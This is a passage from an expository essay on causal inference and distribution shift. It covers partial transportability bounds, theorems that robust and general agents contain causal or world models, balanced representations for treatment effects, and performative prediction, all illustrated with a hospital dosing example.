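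*On Transportability for Structural Causal Bandits* (2025) defines partial transportability as bounding the target quantity within a range narrower than 0 to 1 that holds for every model consistent with the data and the selection diagram. *Generalizing Causal Decision-Making* (2026) finds such ranges by splitting the target quantity into factors, taking each factor that a source shares from that source, and bounding the rest.

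*Partial Transportability for Domain Generalization* (Jalaldoust, Bellot and Bareinboim, 2025) applies the same idea to the developer's problem by bounding a predictor's error in a new environment. With one yes-or-no input and a yes-or-no outcome, people can respond in only four ways: the outcome is always yes, always no, the same as the input, or the opposite. A computer can search all mixtures of these four responses that fit the data and the diagram, and find the one in which the predictor does worst.

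One of their examples shows what causal knowledge contributes here. A yes-or-no outcome has ten causes, and the data include two other features, W and Z. W shares a hidden cause with the outcome, and the noise in W changes in the new environment. Z is mostly a copy of the outcome, and the mechanism that produces Z stays the same.

| Features used | Error, source 1 | Error, source 2 | Error, new environment |
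|---|---|---|---|
| The ten causes and W | 1% | 4% | 49% |
| The ten causes | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| Z | 3% | 5% | 4% |

An analyst who chose the rule with the lowest error in the source data would pick the one that fails, and an analyst who used only causes as predictors would accept an error of 20%. The diagram is useful because it shows that the mechanism that produces Z is stable, even though Z is an effect of the outcome.

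A prediction may fail to transfer even when the source and new environments share the outcome's equation. *Adapting, Fast and Slow* (2025) gives a simple example, and the dose example with severity unrecorded is another. Bounds can still help when this happens. In a simulation, restricting a model to the rules that the source data left possible reduced its error when it had few labeled cases from the new environment, but the advantage disappeared as the number of cases grew.

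### Must a robust agent have a causal model?

The converse claim is more ambitious. Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, prove that any agent able to adapt to a large enough set of shifts must have learned a causal model of the process that generates its data. Their theorem applies under these conditions:

1. The agent observes some variables, makes a decision and receives a utility that depends on the decision and the environment. The decision itself does not change the environment. Prediction and classification meet this condition, but choosing a patient's dose does not.
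2. The best decision depends on how the variables in the environment are distributed.
3. The shifts include every local intervention on every variable, even on variables the agent never sees, and every random mixture of such interventions. A local intervention changes a variable by a fixed rule that ignores the other variables, such as setting it to a constant or adding 1.
4. Under every one of these shifts, the agent's regret (the expected utility it loses through imperfect decisions) is at most δ.

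The agent also knows which shift has occurred. This makes its task easier, so the result holds for agents that adapt without being told.

For almost all such tasks, the agent's decisions then determine an approximate causal graph and probabilities for all the variables that influence the utility. The graph and probabilities are exact if δ is zero. For small δ, the errors in the probabilities grow in proportion to δ, and the graph may omit weak causal links. Richens and Everitt also prove the reverse, that anyone with an accurate causal model can find low-regret decisions under these shifts.

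The proof reads the model off the points at which the agent changes its mind. Suppose an agent predicts whether a patient will recover, and scores 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. If someone gives every patient a treatment, 30% recover. We don't know this figure and can only watch the agent. We announce a mixed intervention: with probability q someone gives the treatment, and otherwise someone makes the patient recover directly. The chance of recovery is then

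0.3q + (1 − q) = 1 − 0.7q.

For small q, the best prediction is "recovers". It changes to "does not recover" when the chance of recovery falls below one half, at q = 0.714. If the agent switches there, we can find the unknown recovery rate p by solving 1 − (1 − p) × 0.714 = 0.5, which gives p = 0.3. We repeat this with the treatment withheld. If the agent now switches at q = 0.556, the recovery rate is 0.1 without treatment and 0.3 with it, so the treatment has an effect. Once we know these probabilities, we can use similar mixtures to find those of variables further back in the graph.

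An imperfect agent lets us estimate p less exactly. If its regret can reach 0.05, it may switch anywhere between q = 0.68 and q = 0.75, and we learn only that p is between 0.26 and 0.33.

### Whether ordinary robustness is enough

The third condition is far stronger than what developers normally test. A typical benchmark holds out one hospital, one state or one style of image. The rule "predict that recovery equals the lab reading" would pass any test in which only the dose or severity changed, even though it contains no information about what the drug does. It would fail under the full range of shifts, which includes overwriting the lab reading. A robust agent would then have to predict from dose and severity.

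Success on a few shifts therefore does not show that a model has learned causal structure. Richens and Everitt expect that an agent robust to fewer shifts would still have learned something causal, but less than the full causal model. As the lab-reading rule shows, the missing part can be exactly what the ward head wants to know. The models that did best on Nastl and Hardt's natural shifts used every available feature, and their success is not evidence of causal knowledge either.

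There is also some truth in the objection that the theorem assumes its conclusion. An agent that reacts correctly to a description of every possible intervention can already answer causal questions, so it is no surprise that we can extract the answers. The result is still nontrivial because the agent only ever reports one decision, such as "recovers", yet those decisions are enough to reconstruct relations among variables that the agent neither observes nor mentions.

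The theorem is perhaps most useful as a limit on what training can achieve. If the available data do not determine the causal model, no training method can guarantee low regret under all these shifts. For example, the two models with normal noise, in which X causes Y or Y causes X, produce identical data but imply different results when someone sets X. A system trained only on those data cannot determine which result to predict, however large it is. It would need interventional data, further assumptions or some data from the new environment.

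### Agents that pursue many goals

The first condition excludes the ward head, whose decisions are supposed to change the patient. According to *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (2026), Ceriscioli and Mohan extended the theorem in 2025 to sequences of decisions that do affect the environment. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) has a related result about new goals instead of new environments. It considers an agent that can observe everything relevant in a world with finitely many states and fixed rules. Its goals are sequences of up to n steps, such as "reach the store room, then find an engineer". For every such goal, the agent's chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance.

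They prove that the agent's choices determine the transition probabilities, meaning the chance P of reaching each next state after each action. The error in each estimate is at most

√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))).

If P is 0.5, δ is 10% and the agent can handle goals of 51 steps, the error is at most about 0.11. For goals of 201 steps, it is at most about 0.05.

The proof again uses either-or choices. For example, we could let a robot choose whether it succeeds when a door opens on at most 30 of 50 pushes or when it opens on more than 30. Its choice shows which outcome it is more likely to achieve, and by repeating the choice with other thresholds, we can narrow down the chance that a push opens the door. But if an agent is optimal only for goals one step ahead, we can learn nothing about these probabilities from its choices.

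Richens and colleagues also tested what happens when this theorem's main assumption fails, which had not been done with the 2024 theorem. They trained agents in a random world with 20 states and 5 actions. Every agent failed completely at some goals, so the guarantee did not apply to any of them. The recovered probabilities were still accurate on average, and became more accurate as the agents learned to handle longer goals. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) relaxes several of the original assumptions and extends the result to less general agents.

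These transition probabilities are a form of interventional prediction, since they describe what follows from the agent's own actions, but they are not a full causal model. Suppose each state consists of two variables, X and Y, and X affects Y within the same time step. In almost all cases, the same transition probabilities would fit equally well if Y affected X instead. An agent could therefore achieve every goal in its own world without being able to predict what would happen if someone else changed X. Richens and colleagues conclude that adapting to new environments requires strictly more knowledge than pursuing new goals in a familiar one. They also stress that their theorem shows only that the information is present in the agent's behavior, not that the agent uses it to plan.

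### Treated and untreated patients as two environments

Effect estimation can be described as a problem of distribution shift. In the hospital with mild and severe cases, 80% of the patients who got the drug were severely ill, compared with 20% of those who did not. A model that predicts recovery with the drug is trained on the patients who got it, but to estimate the drug's effect on everyone, it also has to be accurate for those who did not.

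Shalit, Johansson and Sontag (2016), in *Estimating individual treatment effect*, used this comparison to bound the error of an estimated effect. They consider a neural network that first transforms the patients' features into a new set of numbers, called a representation, and then predicts the outcome with and without treatment. Their bound is

error in effects ≤ 2 × (F₁ + F₀ + B × distance − 2σ²).

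The left side is the mean squared error of the estimated CATE. F₁ and F₀ are the network's errors in predicting the recorded outcomes of treated and untreated patients. The distance measures how differently the two groups are distributed in the representation. B depends on how sharply the prediction error can change between similar patients, and σ² accounts for unpredictable noise.

An analyst can use the records to estimate F₁, F₀ and the distance. In a randomized trial the distance is zero, so only the prediction errors matter. With observational records, the bound is a reason to train the network to minimize its prediction error plus some multiple of the distance. This is called balancing, because the part of the network that predicts outcomes then receives similar inputs for treated and untreated patients. Similar methods adapt predictors to new environments.

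The bound requires ignorability, which here is the invariance assumption that only the mix of patients may differ between the groups. A developer often faces harder shifts, in which the relation between features and outcome also changes. But the developer can collect labeled cases from the new hospital, whereas nobody can record how untreated patients would have done with the drug.

The bound also requires the representation to be one-to-one, so that different patients never become identical. Without this condition, balancing can badly distort the estimated effect. Suppose the network can either keep severity, coded as 0 or 1, or discard it. The Wasserstein distance, a common measure of the distance between groups, is 0.6 if the network keeps severity, since the groups contain 80% and 20% severe cases, and 0 if it discards severity. Discarding severity raises the average squared prediction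 error by 0.64, so if the training objective multiplies the distance by more than about 1.07, the objective is lower without severity. The groups are then perfectly balanced only because the representation omits the confounder, and the estimated effect is −0.2 instead of 1, as in the plain comparison of the two groups.

Melnychuk, Frauen and Feuerriegel (2023), in *Bounds on Representation-Induced Confounding Bias for Treatment Effect Estimation*, give a method for estimating how large this kind of error could be. Melnychuk, Frauen and colleagues (2025), in *Orthogonal Representation Learning for Estimating Causal Quantities*, find that balancing helps only under the extra assumption that effects vary little among the kinds of patients who nearly always or nearly never get the treatment. In general, balancing can't replace the orthogonal methods described earlier, even with a one-to-one representation.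 They recommend learning a representation from the outcomes, estimating the chance of treatment from the original features, and combining the two in an orthogonal estimator. A technique for handling distribution shift thus carries over to effect estimation only if it leaves the confounders intact.

### Predictions that change what they predict

So far the developer's software has only taken in data from the hospital. If doctors act on its predictions, the software becomes one of the causes of recovery. Researchers call this performative prediction.

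Suppose the software predicts recovery from severity before the doctor chooses a dose. In the old records the best prediction is −C, with an average squared error of 2. Doctors now see the prediction and add half a unit of the drug for every unit it falls below average, or remove half a unit for every unit it rises above. The dose changes from C + U_T to 1.5C + U_T, and mean recovery at a given severity becomes −0.5C. The software now underestimates recovery for the sickest patients, because doctors treat them more intensively after seeing its predictions. Its average squared error rises to 2.25.

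The developer might retrain the software on the new records, changing the prediction to −0.5C. Doctors respond to this milder warning with smaller increases, so mean recovery becomes −0.75C. After further rounds, the prediction settles at −0.67C, where it matches the mean recovery it helps produce. If doctors reacted three times as strongly, each round of retraining would overshoot by more than the last, and the predictions would never settle.

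A prediction that has settled may still not be the most useful one. If the software predicted −2C, doctors would raise the dose to 2C + U_T, and the sickest patients would recover as well as everyone else. The prediction would be badly wrong, with an error of 6, but a hospital that wanted equal recoveries might prefer it. Foreseeing these effects before releasing the software is interventional prediction, with the software as the treatment, and it requires the developer to know how doctors respond to predictions and what the drug does.

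The rule T − 2C remains correct throughout, because the prediction affects recovery only through the dose. A doctor who entered a patient's severity and a proposed dose would get a correct prediction. The rule would fail if patients heard the prediction and lost hope, because the prediction would then affect recovery without changing the dose.

Published effect estimates can change behavior too. Pearl and Bareinboim discuss a trial that finds a marker such as cholesterol predicts heart disease well enough to stand in for it. Manufacturers then start selling products that lower cholesterol. Suppose the risk of a heart attack is 10% with high cholesterol and 5% with low, and a drug works only by raising the share of patients with low cholesterol from 20% to 80%. The drug prevents 3 heart attacks per 100 patients. If the new products raise that share to 60% among people not taking the drug,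 but it stays at 80% among those taking it, the drug prevents only 1 per 100. A regulator can calculate the drug's new effect from new observational data if only the marker's response to treatment has changed and no hidden factor confounds the marker with either the drug or heart attacks.

Richens and Everitt's theorem does not cover software like this because it assumes that decisions leave the environment unchanged, though they expect that it could be extended. For now, a predictor's robustness while nobody acted on its predictions is little evidence of how it will perform once people do.

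### Different questions or different emphases?

The best case for treating the three goals as one subject is that they all involve predicting what happens under conditions that differ from those in the data. Shalit and colleagues quote Pearl's description of causal modeling as generalizing "from behavior under one set of conditions to behavior under another set". Selection diagrams make this idea precise. For the ward head, the new condition is a different rule for choosing doses. For the developer, it is another hospital. For the regulator, it is two imaginary hospitals, one where everyone gets one dose and one where everyone gets the other. Kostin and colleagues treat invariant prediction as a special case of transportability. Richens and Everitt go further and call adapting to shifts equivalent to learning a causal model. On this view, the goals differ only in which changes matter and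 how precise the answer must be.

The goals arguably differ in principle, because a researcher can succeed completely at one and fail at another, even with unlimited data. With the lab reading, the developer can make stable predictions at both hospitals, but the regulator learns nothing about the drug. Conversely, the regulator can learn the drug's effect from a random supply shortage even if nobody recorded severity, but the shortage doesn't give the developer a stable rule for predicting recovery from the dose.

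The goals can also conflict. In *CaTs and DAGs*, Vowels, Rochat and Akbari (2024) built a neural network that computes each variable only from its causes in a given graph. In a simulation, the network with the true graph estimated the average effect with an error of 0.06, compared with 2.33 for an ordinary network. But the ordinary network predicted the outcome better, with a mean squared error of 0.56 compared with 1.00. The information that improved its predictions also distorted its estimate of the effect, so neither network's larger error was a failure of training.

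This difference remains despite the equivalence that Richens and Everitt prove, because their result applies to an agent that can handle every shift. Such an agent has the whole causal model, which is enough to answer all three kinds of question. Real researchers have part of a model, and the part that is enough for one goal may be useless for another.

However, the ward head's goal is closer to the regulator's than to the developer's. The ward head and the regulator both want to know about recovery when someone sets the dose. Their goals differ in emphasis because they consider different numbers of actions and need different degrees of certainty. The developer wants to predict a different quantity, which is recovery for patients as they come, with whatever doses their doctors chose.
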